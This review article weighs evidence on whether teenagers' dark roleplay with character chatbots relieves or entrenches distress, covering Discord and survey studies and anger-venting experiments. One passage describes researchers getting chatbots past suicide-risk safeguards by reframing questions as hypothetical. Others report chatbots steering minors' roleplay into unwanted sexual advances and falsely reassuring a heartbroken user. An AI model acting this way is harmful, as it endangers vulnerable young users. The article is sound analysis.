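# Dark roleplay with chatbots: does it relieve or entrench distress in adolescents?

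## What dark roleplay is, and what counts as relief

Dark roleplay is interactive fiction in which the user plays a part in scenes of cruelty, loss, abuse, self-harm, death or violence. People have long done this with one another at game tables and on web forums. In the 2020s, teenagers also began doing it with chatbots, on platforms where users talk with characters that other users have written. Some teenagers say it helps them cope with distress.

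A scene can be short and quiet. A fourteen-year-old girl types that she carries her tray to the table where her three friends are sitting. The chatbot, which plays all three, writes that one of them slides a bag onto the empty chair and says, "Sorry, we're saving it." The girl types that she stays standing and asks what she did wrong. The second friend says, without looking up from her phone, "Nothing. You're just kind of a lot."

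That exchange is invented, but the set-up is real. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of what young users of the roleplay platform Character.AI wrote on its official Discord server, describes a 14-year-old who had built "fake friends", a trio of characters who exclude the user. The girl at the table may well feel better when she closes the app, but knowing whether she is better off the next day, or in three months, needs separate evidence.

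### Where the boundaries lie

If the girl had typed that her friends froze her out at lunch and that she hates them, she would have been venting, which means expressing a bad feeling without trying to change how she sees its cause. If she had asked what to do about it, or asked for comfort, she would have been seeking emotional support. In both cases she would have been speaking as herself about her own day, whereas in roleplay she speaks through a character, in events that she and the chatbot make up as they go. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, makes the same distinction, coding venting and comfort together as emotional support and counting roleplay separately.

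The same study leaves sexual roleplay out of its roleplay category and groups it with romance. This makes sense because sexual content involving minors raises legal and moral questions that a sad scene does not. But chatbots don't always keep the two separate. Young users on the Discord server complained that characters kept adding romance to other kinds of story. One described a foster-father character who made advances to the user's 16-year-old character when she came to him for comfort.

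Dark roleplay covers the same subjects as dark novels, but a roleplayer writes half the lines and so can change the story, which a novel's reader can't do. Roleplay also usually has no ending written in advance, as a novel does.

Finally, dark roleplay needs to be distinguished from requests for dangerous information, which are sometimes disguised. A workable test is whether the reply would be of practical use outside the story, since a story can include a fatal overdose without naming the dose. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers first claimed to be at high risk and then reframed their questions to chatbots as hypothetical or academic. Most of the models gave enough information to answer the original question in fewer than two turns. Presenting the questions as fiction could have the same effect.

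Users cross these lines in the middle of a conversation. In one example from *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a young person is talking with a chatbot playing Michael Myers, the killer from the *Halloween* films, and asks it to break character and speak to them directly. The conversation began as horror and became something close to a request for support. So it makes more sense to classify scenes than teenagers or apps.

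### How a chatbot produces a scene

The character's lines come from a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates which word or piece of a word (a token) is likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how this becomes a conversation. The developer puts a description of a character, often with sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The model then continues the whole text as a script, and the user sees only the new lines.

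On Character.AI, a character's creator supplies its name, a short summary, a longer definition and a greeting. Players commonly put speech in quotation marks and actions in italics or between asterisks. The platform's guide for creators, *character book*, lists four influences on any reply: the character's attributes, the ratings users have given it, the persona the user has set up, and the conversation so far.

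As a conversation gets longer, it tends to have more influence on the model's replies. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor with a script, because the opening description is brief and the dialogue gradually extends or overwrites it. By the fortieth message, the girl has written much of the text that the model is continuing. If she has written herself as unwanted throughout, another line that treats her as unwanted is a likely continuation, and the model needs no judgement about her to produce it.

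Developers also train most models further to be polite and helpful. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, in a model that can still write many others. This may be one reason for a complaint from the Discord server that villains suddenly become moral and refuse to kill anyone. Another possible reason is content filtering by classifiers, which are separate programs that check messages for prohibited material. Character.AI's guidelines, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, provide for stricter classifiers and a narrower choice of characters for under-18s.

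Memory is limited too. *Chat Memory & Context Management*, a user guide from the roleplay platform JanitorAI, put the capacity of the platform's own model at 8,000 to 9,000 tokens in mid-2025, or very roughly 6,000 words. Past that point the model loses earlier parts of the story, so in a long scene about a death, the chatbot may lose track of who died. The character description takes up some of the same space. SillyTavern, a program for running roleplay characters, warns users that a 1,000-token description fills half of a 2,048-token memory.

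Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which is free conversation with no fixed story, choices or end. Blake and colleagues note that users can easily sign up with a false age.

### Ten minutes, the next day, three months

Relief is a fall in bad feeling during or shortly after an activity. Recovery is a fall in symptoms that lasts for weeks or months. Entrenchment is distress that lasts longer, or returns more strongly, because of the activity. One activity can produce both relief and entrenchment because they occur at different times.

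Suppose the girl feels calmer ten minutes after the lunch-table scene. The next day she is thinking about her friends again, and she opens the app at break to replay the scene. Three months later she plays it most nights and has stopped eating lunch with anyone. Every session brought relief, which gave her a reason to come back. But she may have spent those evenings ruminating, which means going over a distressing matter repeatedly without moving towards a solution or a new view of it.

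She might instead cry during the scene and feel worse at ten minutes. The next day she could write a version in which her character picks up the tray and sits somewhere else, and after a few weeks lose interest in the whole thing. In either case, her mood at ten minutes would have been a poor guide to whether the roleplay helped.

Researchers usually measure such moods as negative affect, which is people's own ratings of unpleasant feelings such as anger, fear or sadness. They separate this from arousal, or how physically activated a person is, which is high in rage and fear and low in sadness. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a study of young adults in which venting with an AI reduced negative affect more when arousal was medium to high. If roleplay works similarly, a furious scene might bring more immediate relief than a mournful one.

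### Telling an effect from a mood that passes

Most bad moods lift by themselves, so a girl who feels better after a roleplay scene might have felt better whatever she did. Researchers can account for this with a randomised comparison, in which they assign people by chance to the activity or to a control group that does something else, and then compare the groups.

In an invented example, researchers recruit 400 teenagers who have just fallen out with a friend. Half act out the quarrel with a chatbot and half play a puzzle game. Both groups begin with an average distress of 7 out of 10. Ten minutes later, the average is 4.5 in the roleplay group and 5.0 in the puzzle group. Distress fell by 2.5 points among the roleplayers, but it also fell by 2 points among the puzzle players, so the advantage of roleplay over the puzzle game is half a point.

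Studies use different scales, so researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, to get a standardised effect size. If the standard deviation here is 2 points, the 0.5-point difference gives an effect size of 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.25, about 60% of the roleplayers would feel better than the average puzzler, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

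Suppose the same teenagers fill in a depression questionnaire three months later. The roleplay group averages 9 points and the puzzle group 8, with a standard deviation of 5. The roleplay group is now worse off by 0.2 standard deviations, but a researcher who measured only at ten minutes would have reported a modest benefit.

### Two hypotheses

According to the recovery hypothesis, the relief is the start of a lasting improvement. One version, the catharsis hypothesis, is that expressing or acting out a feeling discharges it. In other versions, the user improves by getting used to a painful scene or coming to see it differently. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, playing the scene rehearses the distress, and any relief mostly encourages the user to play it again.

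| Time after the scene | Recovery hypothesis | Entrenchment hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Usually less negative affect than in a control group, though a painful scene may raise it for a while | Less, the same or more |
| Next day | Fewer unwanted thoughts about the event and less pull to replay it | The thoughts return, and so does the user, to much the same scene |
| Three months | Fewer symptoms than in a control group; the scenes change or stop | More symptoms than in a control group; the scenes continue or multiply |

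The first row is the easiest to study, but it barely distinguishes the two. It is also possible that dark roleplay makes no lasting difference, in which case the groups would look alike at three months.

### How little direct evidence there is

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following this timeline. The researchers built a platform modelled on Character.AI and had 102 adults use it for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stop for a week. Participants rated their mood on arrival, after five minutes and after ten, and answered a standard depression questionnaire at the start, on day 7 and on day 14. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

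Mood rose within the day in all four groups, although in the anxious group the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Average mood also rose among people who mainly talked with harsh or antagonistic characters, by 0.19 to 1.17 points depending on the group. Over the week, however, mood fell among the 12 anxious participants. Depression scores had dropped by day 7 in the two groups with the highest loneliness and anxiety. In one of these, a group of ten people with milder distress, the scores rose again after use stopped. Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration.

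That reading is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. There was no control group, and people who score high on a depression questionnaire tend to score lower the next time regardless of what they do in between, because some of them were having a bad week. A rise after stopping would also be expected if the chatbot had been helping. The rise itself is doubtful, because the reported p-value (0.040) doesn't match the test statistic printed beside it (Z = 1.05), which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, too high to rule out chance. The study also wasn't specifically about dark roleplay. The researchers counted violent content in about one exchange in ten and self-harm in fewer than one in two hundred. All participants were over 18, and the study excluded people with serious mental-health conditions.

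Related questions have been studied with stronger designs. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or a game without AI, but it asked about their social lives, not about painful scenes. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a pooled analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, found small to moderate reductions in distress, but the chatbots were designed to provide support. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider field, found that randomised trials tend to test therapeutic chatbots like these, while research on companion chatbots is more often observational or based on interviews. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbot use affects their suicide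 risk or whether they seek help.

The case for or against dark roleplay therefore rests on analogies with experiments on venting anger, studies of friends who dwell on problems together, treatments that replay painful memories, and research on dark fiction. Each only partly matches the case of the girl at the lunch table. In anger experiments, people act on a feeling, as she does, but researchers typically measure the result within minutes. Trials of trauma treatment follow patients for months, but a therapist helps choose the scene, watches how the patient responds, and decides when to stop.

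## What teenagers do in dark roleplay and why they say they do it

The 14-year-old who built the "fake friends" also made a character called "Your younger, annoying sister". Blake and colleagues don't quote a reason for either. But other young users of the same Discord server gave reasons, and their posts are probably the most detailed record so far of why teenagers seek out painful or violent scenes.

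### The Discord study

The server had more than 500,000 members. Blake and colleagues observed it from July 2024 to March 2025, before Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and collected most of their data in the final three months. Members introduce themselves in a dedicated channel, often giving their age, pronouns, hobbies and favourite characters. The researchers analysed 4,172 of these introductions.

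Half of them (2,088) came from users who said they were 13 to 17. A third of users gave no age. Among those who did, about three in four were 13 to 17. Women and non-binary people made up 62% of all users. Of the under-18s, 59% said they had created at least one character. The channel didn't ask about mental health, but about 15% of the 13- to 17-year-olds mentioned a concern, compared with 12% of adults. It is unknown how many others had a concern but didn't mention it.

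To study motives, the researchers used 148 posts by under-18s in three other channels, where members request features, comment on the platform and tell the stories behind their characters. They grouped the posts by hand into provisional themes, then merged these over fortnightly discussions. The team's summary for general readers, *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026), gives a total of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. That matches the 2,088 introductions plus the 148 other posts, so only about one post in fifteen came from the channels used to study motives.

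### What they play

Three kinds of play in the study can be dark. In angsty play, users seek out sorrow, fear or emotional cruelty. One described a character as "hurt, no comfort", a fan fiction term for stories in which someone suffers and nobody makes it better. Others wrote about a soldier who comes home traumatised and hates himself, or a childhood best friend who manipulates the user. Blake and colleagues call this type of character a Dark Soul.

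In transgressive play, the fun is in doing something forbidden. Users described a kidnapping, a shooting in a Walmart, and a group chat in which Ukraine shot Russia. One posted a screenshot of striking a character with lightning over and over while typing "again, again, again". The character type that fits this play is the Trickster, whom users can provoke, shock or fight. A 15-year-old's favourite was Alice the Bully, a character with more than 316 million chats. The teenager had found her through a YouTube video about putting her in her place. Blake and colleagues compare this kind of play to *The Sims*, a household simulation game in which children have long starved their characters on purpose.

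Reality play draws on the user's own life. Its typical character is a Proxy, who stands in for someone the user knows. The "fake friends" are part of this kind of play. Much reality play isn't dark. One 17-year-old recreated middle school out of nostalgia. But a 14-year-old preferred family characters "because I have family issues", and another 17-year-old designed a foster-care agent who works with child protection to stand up for children.

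The same character can serve different purposes. In one example from the study, one teenager might go to a brooding neighbour to get anger out, another for a dramatic story, and another to cheer him up. Blake and colleagues therefore classify purposes separately from characters, as restoration (getting back to an even mood), exploration (experimenting and testing limits) or transformation (working on one's identity or a difficult experience). A parent or a filter might not be able to identify the purpose from the chat log.

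### The reasons they give

The users' own explanations were plainer than those categories. They imply different standards for judging whether the roleplay worked.

| Reason | Example from the server | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Wanting some "angst" to liven up a dull day | The user had a good time |
| Craft | Inventing a cursed spirit whose story grew to three books | The writing got better |
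| Crying on purpose | Planning a cry before school | The user felt better afterwards than without the scene |
| Getting anger out | Turning to "angst bots" when angry | Anger fell further than in a control group, and stayed down |
| Projecting one's own problems | Playing characters with mental-health problems and projecting onto them | Weeks later, the user had fewer symptoms than a control group |

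Boredom and craft have little to do with distress. A teenager who plays out a tragedy to pass the time may have no distress to relieve or entrench. One older user recalled long childhood roleplays in which characters were tortured, and insisted that "it meant nothing". That may well be true of a lot of transgressive play.

But the reasons also overlap. One user planned to cry themselves to sleep with an angst bot at 2 a.m. and gave boredom as the reason. This could be a joke, a taste for sad stories or a sign of low mood, and a one-line post isn't enough to tell which. Another explained the cry before school by writing "you just gotta burst sometimes". This explanation and the claim about getting anger out both express the catharsis hypothesis.

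In projection, the character gives the user a way to put a problem into words. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user found panic easier to describe through a roleplay scene than to explain directly to someone. Describing it this way could be a step towards telling a person or a substitute for doing so.

Blake and colleagues see some of this play as emotional processing and compare it to psychodrama, a form of therapy in which people act out scenes from their lives. This interpretation goes further than their data. For example, they list the "fake friends" as a way to re-author a painful time at school, but the only description they report is of three friends who exclude the user. They don't report whether or how the story changes.

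### Quentin and his friends

A New York Times reporter spent a year talking with a teenager called Quentin and his friends. The Star also ran the resulting article, in April 2026, as *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots*. Quentin started at 13 and enjoyed what he called "funny violence", such as running characters over with a lawn mower. He spent about an hour on chatbots after school and up to five hours at weekends.

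He also turned to them when he felt low, as he did after a close friend betrayed his trust. He called the chatbots "a great way to distract yourself" and didn't say he acted out the betrayal. Distraction is almost the opposite of catharsis, because it works by getting away from a feeling. Some users on the Discord server likewise wanted gore as an escape from reality. If the relief comes from distraction, the violence may not matter much, and a puzzle game might work as well.

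Quentin's friend Sophia used chatbots for comfort. When a boyfriend broke up with her, she asked chatbots playing her favourite fictional characters whether he would come back, and they assured her he would. The reassurance may have helped for an evening, but it could also have kept her waiting for him.

Another friend, Langdon, once talked to chatbots for 14 hours straight and stopped only when his tablet broke. When he got a new one months later, he had largely lost interest. Quentin's use fell after he and Sophia began dating. His friends thought he seemed happier, and he credited giving up chatbots, partly because he was no longer up late talking to them. But he also had a new girlfriend and had been seeing a therapist, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. He regretted the hundreds of hours he had spent talking to chatbots, but thought they had improved his writing and perhaps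 made it easier to talk about his feelings.

### What their accounts can establish

A teenager who writes that angst bots help with anger knows best how she felt that evening, so her post is evidence that she felt relief. It doesn't show whether the roleplay caused the relief or whether it lasted. Blake and colleagues had no control group, didn't measure anyone's mood or symptoms, and didn't see the conversations. People can also misjudge what relieved them, especially when the feeling was anger.

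Who posts also matters, because people who join a product's official server tend to like the product. Someone who tried a few angsty scenes, felt worse and deleted the app is unlikely to be there to describe it. Nobody checked ages, so some of the "15-year-olds" may be 12 or 25. Blake and colleagues also suspect that users underreport serious problems and favour funny stories, since they choose what to share in public.

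Other samples contain more reports of problems. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds on the Character.AI subreddit. Posts about reliance will naturally describe more problems than posts in a channel for character stories, so neither sample can show what proportion of teenagers dark roleplay helps or harms.

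The Discord posts are stronger evidence that the practice exists and that some teenagers care about it, because many of those posting wrote to complain that they couldn't do it properly.

### Too tame and too forward

One user whose villains kept turning moral begged, "Please make villain bots actually evil." Others objected to the filters, which often flagged scenes that would be unremarkable in the games and cartoons these teenagers liked, such as a dragon attacking a village or one character punching another. A 13-year-old who roleplayed with mafia bosses asked for enough violence to punch them before a warning appeared. Another user wanted to describe scars and wounds. A few asked for far more, including a detailed description of a character torn in two.

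But young users also complained that chatbots took the roleplay too far in directions they hadn't chosen. One who mostly played siblings said the characters kept insisting that the user's character was adopted, so that a romance could begin. Others said characters ignored their stated sexual orientation or became jealous when nothing in the description called for it. Some suggested that characters should ask for consent before starting a romance. Quentin's group also complained about unwanted flirting.

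*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) examined 2,468 Character.AI character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts from users of all ages. A substantial number of the romantic characters had violence or a power imbalance written into their descriptions, often with the user in the weaker position. Some users thought the chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, while many found them too restrained. Adults and teenagers both seem to run into these problems.

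These complaints are compatible. A user who starts a fight with a mafia boss has chosen the danger and can usually see what is coming, but one whose character goes to a foster father for comfort and meets a sexual advance has lost control of the scene. Any account of whether dark roleplay relieves distress has to distinguish these cases, since the second user may have come for relief and left with a new source of distress.

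### How common it is

Large surveys measure teenagers' chatbot use more broadly, without separating out dark roleplay. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 47% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for fun or entertainment. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes roleplay, friendship, romance and emotional support.

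*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what young people typed into chatbot apps. The data came from Aura, a company that sells child-safety software to parents. Its app includes an optional keyboard that records a child's typing. Between January and September 2025, the keyboard recorded what 3,363 US children and teenagers typed into chatbot apps. The researchers divided the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model labelled each one by theme, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against human ones.

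Violence appeared on 15% of these days, and 21% of the children had at least one such day. Roleplay that was neither romantic nor sexual appeared on 9% of days. Children sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on only 3% of days, and for anger or frustration on 1%. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some young people may cope with distress through entertainment such as roleplay instead of asking for help, but they could not test this because they had no measure of distress.

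The true share of days with dark roleplay could be above or below 15%, because none of these percentages counts dark roleplay itself. The violence label covered any message that described, communicated or inflicted violence, even a slap, whether or not it was part of a story. There was no label for grief, humiliation or exclusion, so the girl at the lunch table would have counted under general roleplay, along with a child pretending to be a dragon.

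Violence was more common among younger users, appearing on 15% to 24% of days among those under 12 and on 6% to 8% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Some of this gap may reflect which families buy the monitoring app, since parents may be quicker to monitor a young child who already worries them, and older teenagers are better at avoiding monitoring. Some of the recorded ages are also wrong, including those of eight users listed as one-year-olds.

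The days with violence also had the highest average word counts, which Maheux and colleagues read as a sign of greater engagement. A simpler explanation may be that one violent message was enough to label the whole day, so days when a child typed more would tend to be labeled violent even if the violence did nothing to prolong them. And because the keyboard recorded only the child's side, the researchers couldn't see whether the child or the chatbot had started the violence.

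Aura's earlier *State of the Youth* report (2025) had more alarming numbers. It found that companionship made up 42% of children's AI use and that 37% of those interactions included violence. Half of the violent interactions also included sexual roleplay. Among 11-year-olds using AI for companionship, the share with violence was 44%. In OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), Scott Kollins, Aura's chief medical officer and a co-author of the journal article, described the violent chats as roleplay about harming someone.

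The 37% and the 15% are almost certainly the same finding. Both come from more than 3,000 children and about 42,000 days of activity. If 42% of days of chatbot use involved companionship, and 37% of those involved violence, then roughly 15% of all days of chatbot use involved both. Aura's report left other uses, such as homework, out of the denominator. Axios' *AI companions* then presented the figures as survey responses, although Aura had taken them from children's devices. Aura has a commercial interest in worried parents. This is a reason to prefer the journal article, which sets out its definitions and limits, to the company's summary, although six of the article's nine authors work at Aura.

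*What Parents Can See* drew on general forums for teenagers and for parents, a less committed group than Character.AI's Discord members. Roleplay or other imaginative use came up in 16% of the 1,489 teenage posts about AI companions and 17% of the 139 posts by parents. Most of what both groups described was casual, such as talking to a chatbot playing Batman or shouting at one playing Ed Sheeran. A smaller set of teenage posts described deliberately transgressive scenes, one of which involved gore. These percentages are shares of posts and can't be converted into shares of teenagers, but the findings suggest that dark play is more prominent on the Discord server than among teenage users in general.

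The two groups disagreed much more about risk. Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%, partly because parents often post after discovering something on a child's phone. The researchers also argue that parents notice a habit when it leaves traces outside the chat, such as late nights, or when the messages stand out in the log. Parents would probably not notice if their daughter replayed a lunch-table scene for ten minutes after school.

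## Whether acting out anger reduces it

The teenager who planned a cry before school explained that "you just gotta burst sometimes". The remark reflects the catharsis hypothesis, which holds that feelings build up until they come out and that people are better off after releasing them. Psychologists have tested this mainly on anger, often by asking people to hit something. Most of their results go against the hypothesis, though they show less harm from venting than the strongest warnings imply.

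### From tragedy to pressure

The Greek word *katharsis* means cleansing or purging. Aristotle used it in the *Poetics*, in the fourth century BC, for the effect of tragedy on pity and fear in an audience that watched other people suffer but did not act anything out. He said little about how this works, and scholars still argue over whether he meant that the audience gets rid of these emotions or refines them.

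Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, two Viennese doctors, presented catharsis as a treatment in *Studies on Hysteria* (1895). They thought that people could fall ill from holding back their reaction to a distressing event, and could recover by recalling the event and discharging the feeling attached to it. They saw revenge as the natural discharge after an insult, but believed that words could work almost as well. Roleplay with a chatbot also uses words, so it is closer to their theory than to most of the experiments that later tested it.

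Freud's ideas led to the hydraulic model of anger. In this model, frustration produces anger, which builds up like fluid under pressure, and a person who never vents it will eventually explode. If the model is right, people should feel less angry and behave less aggressively after venting.

*Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) describes an early experiment, from 1959, in which an accomplice of the researcher insulted the participants and half of them then hammered nails for ten minutes. When they got the chance to criticise the accomplice, those who had hammered nails were more hostile than those who had not. In 1977, Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the research and concluded that venting doesn't reduce aggression and may increase it. They found that venting could lower physical arousal, but only when people expressed their anger directly to the person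 who had provoked them and didn't expect retaliation. Venting on a substitute did not lower arousal.

### The punching bag

In 1999, Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack tested whether believing in catharsis makes it work. They gave 360 students a fake newspaper article that either recommended taking anger out on an object or debunked the idea, and angered half of the students. According to the press release *Despite Popular Myth That "Venting" Reduces Anger, There Is No Scientific Basis*, angry students who had read the favourable article were the most eager to hit a punching bag.

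In a second experiment, 700 other students were each insulted by an unseen partner. Some then hit a punching bag for two minutes, as Colburn (1999) reported in *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger*. The students then played a computer contest in which they could blast a slow opponent with noise. The opponent was either the person who had insulted them or someone who had not, and the researchers measured aggression by how loud and long the blasts were. Students who had read the article in favour of venting and then hit the bag were more aggressive than those who had read the article against it.

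Expecting relief didn't make the students less aggressive, as it should have if catharsis worked like a placebo. But it's hard to tell how much of the extra aggression came from hitting the bag, because reading an article in favor of venting may also make a loud blast seem more acceptable.

In Bushman's 2002 experiment, which didn't use articles, 600 students each wrote a paragraph about abortion. Each got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student, who didn't exist. Bushman then divided the participants into three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a photograph of someone exercising. The third sat quietly for two minutes. Everyone then rated their mood and played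 the noise game against the critic.

| Group | Anger (15 to 75) | Aggression (0 = average) | Positive mood (10 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thinking of the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 | 30.1 |
| Hit the bag, thinking of fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 | 29.7 |
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 | 29.6 |

The students who thought about the critic were angrier than both other groups. The effect size relative to the group that sat quietly was 0.31, so about 62% of them were angrier than the average student in that group. They were also more aggressive than that group, by a similar margin. The students who thought about fitness didn't differ reliably from those who sat quietly in anger or aggression. Positive mood was about the same in all three groups.

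Bushman compared venting to "using gasoline to put out a fire", which is a strong image for a difference of 3.5 points on a scale with a range of 60. The students rated their anger only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that hitting the bag made anyone angrier than before. All three groups may have been calming down, the first more slowly than the others. A student in that group could have felt better for hitting the bag and still have ended up angrier than if she had sat still.

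The experiment also lacked a group that thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the extra anger may have come entirely from the thinking. The number of punches is consistent with this, since the fitness group hit the bag more often than the group that thought about the critic (128 times on average, against 112) but was less angry.

When these students ranked ten activities by how much they wanted to do them, only 6% of men and 1% of women put hitting a bag first. Most of those who hit it therefore did so because an experimenter asked them to, whereas teenagers choose to open an "angst bot".

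### What 154 studies add up to

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It separated activities that lower arousal, such as breathing exercises, meditation and yoga, from those that raise it, such as running or hitting a bag. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which works like the effect sizes above. A negative value means less anger or aggression.

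The average effect of calming activities was −0.63, a moderate benefit. Arousing activities made no difference on average (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). This does not show that venting makes people angrier, and the interval suggests that any average increase in anger is small.

Only seven of the 146 separate results behind the figure came from punching or kicking an object, so it isn't mainly a measure of venting either. Those seven showed a slight reduction in anger on average (−0.13), but this could be due to chance. Most of the others came from exercise, and they varied widely. Jogging increased anger (0.71), while ball sports (−0.36) and physical education classes (−0.30) reduced it. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest this is because jogging is monotonous and ball games are fun, but this is a guess.

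Arousing activities were associated with more anger among students (0.33) and less among everyone else (−0.18). The setting may explain part of this difference. The average effect was 0.26 in laboratories, just short of statistical significance, and −0.17 in places such as schools. The evidence that acting out anger does harm comes from certain laboratory experiments, such as Bushman's, in which people dwelt on the offence.

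The calming result is also limited because most of those participants had not just been provoked. Among those who had, the benefit was only −0.22, with an interval that just reached zero. Meditation may be better at making people calmer over several weeks than at calming someone who is already furious.

Exercise looks more helpful in studies of young people. In *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, Zhang and Lee (2026) pooled 25 studies of 2,772 children and adolescents aged 6 to 20. Those in exercise programmes had less anger (−0.64) and less overall aggression (−0.87) than control groups, though results varied widely between studies. *Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents*, an earlier analysis with only five studies of anger, found a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance. These programmes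 ran for weeks, and some taught karate or football. They offered practice in self-control and time with other children, so any benefit may not have come from discharging anger. Zhang and Lee excluded single sessions, which would have better tested whether discharging anger helps.

### How acting out could keep anger going

Suppose a boy is furious because a friend shared his private messages. He gives a chatbot character the friend's name and writes a scene in which he beats the friend up. Researchers have proposed several ways this could keep him angry.

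One explanation comes from a theory that Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer published in 1962, in which an emotion consists of physical arousal plus the label a person gives it. If the fight keeps the boy's heart racing and the name on the screen reminds him why, he stays angry. Kjærvik and Bushman therefore recommend calming activities, which remove the arousal. But arousal can't be the whole explanation, or ball games would make people angrier and Bushman's fitness group would have been the angriest of the three.

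Bushman prefers the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz's account, in which memory links hostile thoughts to one another, to angry feelings and to impulses to act. Calling up one makes the others easier to call up, which is called priming. The boy writes a punch and thinks of the messages, then of an older slight, then of what he will do on Monday, and he feels some anger with each one.

Rumination can prolong anger even when people don't hit anything, because they return to the offence before the anger has had time to fade. In a 1998 experiment that Bushman describes, students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly and then wrote for 20 minutes. Those who wrote about themselves and their emotions were angrier afterwards than those who wrote about neutral subjects such as the layout of the local post office. In two other experiments, one with an eight-hour rumination period, provoked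 people who had ruminated were more aggressive towards someone else who made a minor mistake.

The relief may also be part of the problem, because if the scene feels good, the boy learns to associate aggression with feeling good and is more likely to repeat it. *Keep Out! Why the "Anger Room" Is Not a Good Place*, an article from the International Society for Research on Aggression, makes this argument about businesses that let customers smash furniture. It cites a study in which the people whose heart rate fell most after an aggressive act were the most aggressive later.

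There is some evidence that people act out anger to feel better. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001), in *Do People Aggress to Improve Their Mood?*, led some participants to believe that venting anger relieves it, and then insulted them. These participants responded more aggressively than a control group, except when they believed that a pill had frozen their mood. They apparently had less reason to retaliate when they didn't expect it to make them feel better.

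This learning mechanism is the closest match to the entrenchment hypothesis, but the research measured aggression towards other people. A teenager could develop a habit of writing violent scenes without becoming more aggressive at school, and the habit might or might not prolong their distress.

### When a good mood looks like less anger

When people say that acting out anger helps, it may have improved their mood without reducing their anger. In two studies reported in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021) had a total of 403 regular gamers, mostly men in their twenties, fill in short questionnaires before and after each gaming session for two weeks.

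Mood improved slightly after playing, by 0.16 points on a nine-point scale in the first study and 0.28 in the second. Aggressive feelings, such as being irritated or heated, also rose slightly, by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. They rose after both violent and non-violent games, and rose more when the game was competitive or the player did badly.

At the end, the players rated how strongly they believed that violent games reduce aggression. Those who had been in a better mood after violent games believed it more strongly. In the second study, the belief had no detectable relation to how aggressive players had felt after playing. Kersten and Greitemeyer conclude that players mistake being in a better mood for feeling less aggressive.

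The teenagers who recommend angst bots for anger could be making the same mistake. But the gamers are a poor test of whether violent play can discharge strong anger, because their aggressive feelings before playing averaged only about 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1. A better mood also has some value in itself, so a teenager who feels better after a violent scene has had relief even if she is wrong about what changed.

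### Pupils aged 12 to 15

The participants closest in age to the teenagers on Discord were pupils at a junior high school in Hunan, China. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when pupils take out their anger at a provocation on someone who didn't cause it.

In the first experiment, 31 pupils played two rounds of a reaction game against opponents who could blast them with noise but whom they couldn't punish. One opponent usually chose loud blasts and the other usually chose quiet ones. After each round, the pupils faced a new, innocent opponent, and only the pupils could give out blasts. When the provocation had been harsh, their negative feelings fell and their positive feelings rose after they blasted the innocent opponent. Neither changed significantly when the provocation had been mild.

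In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave 65 pupils the harsh provocation, then required some to give only quiet blasts and others only loud ones. Negative feelings fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The paper reports that positive feelings rose only among those who gave quiet blasts, but the statistics printed for each group match the other group's size, so the labels may be swapped.

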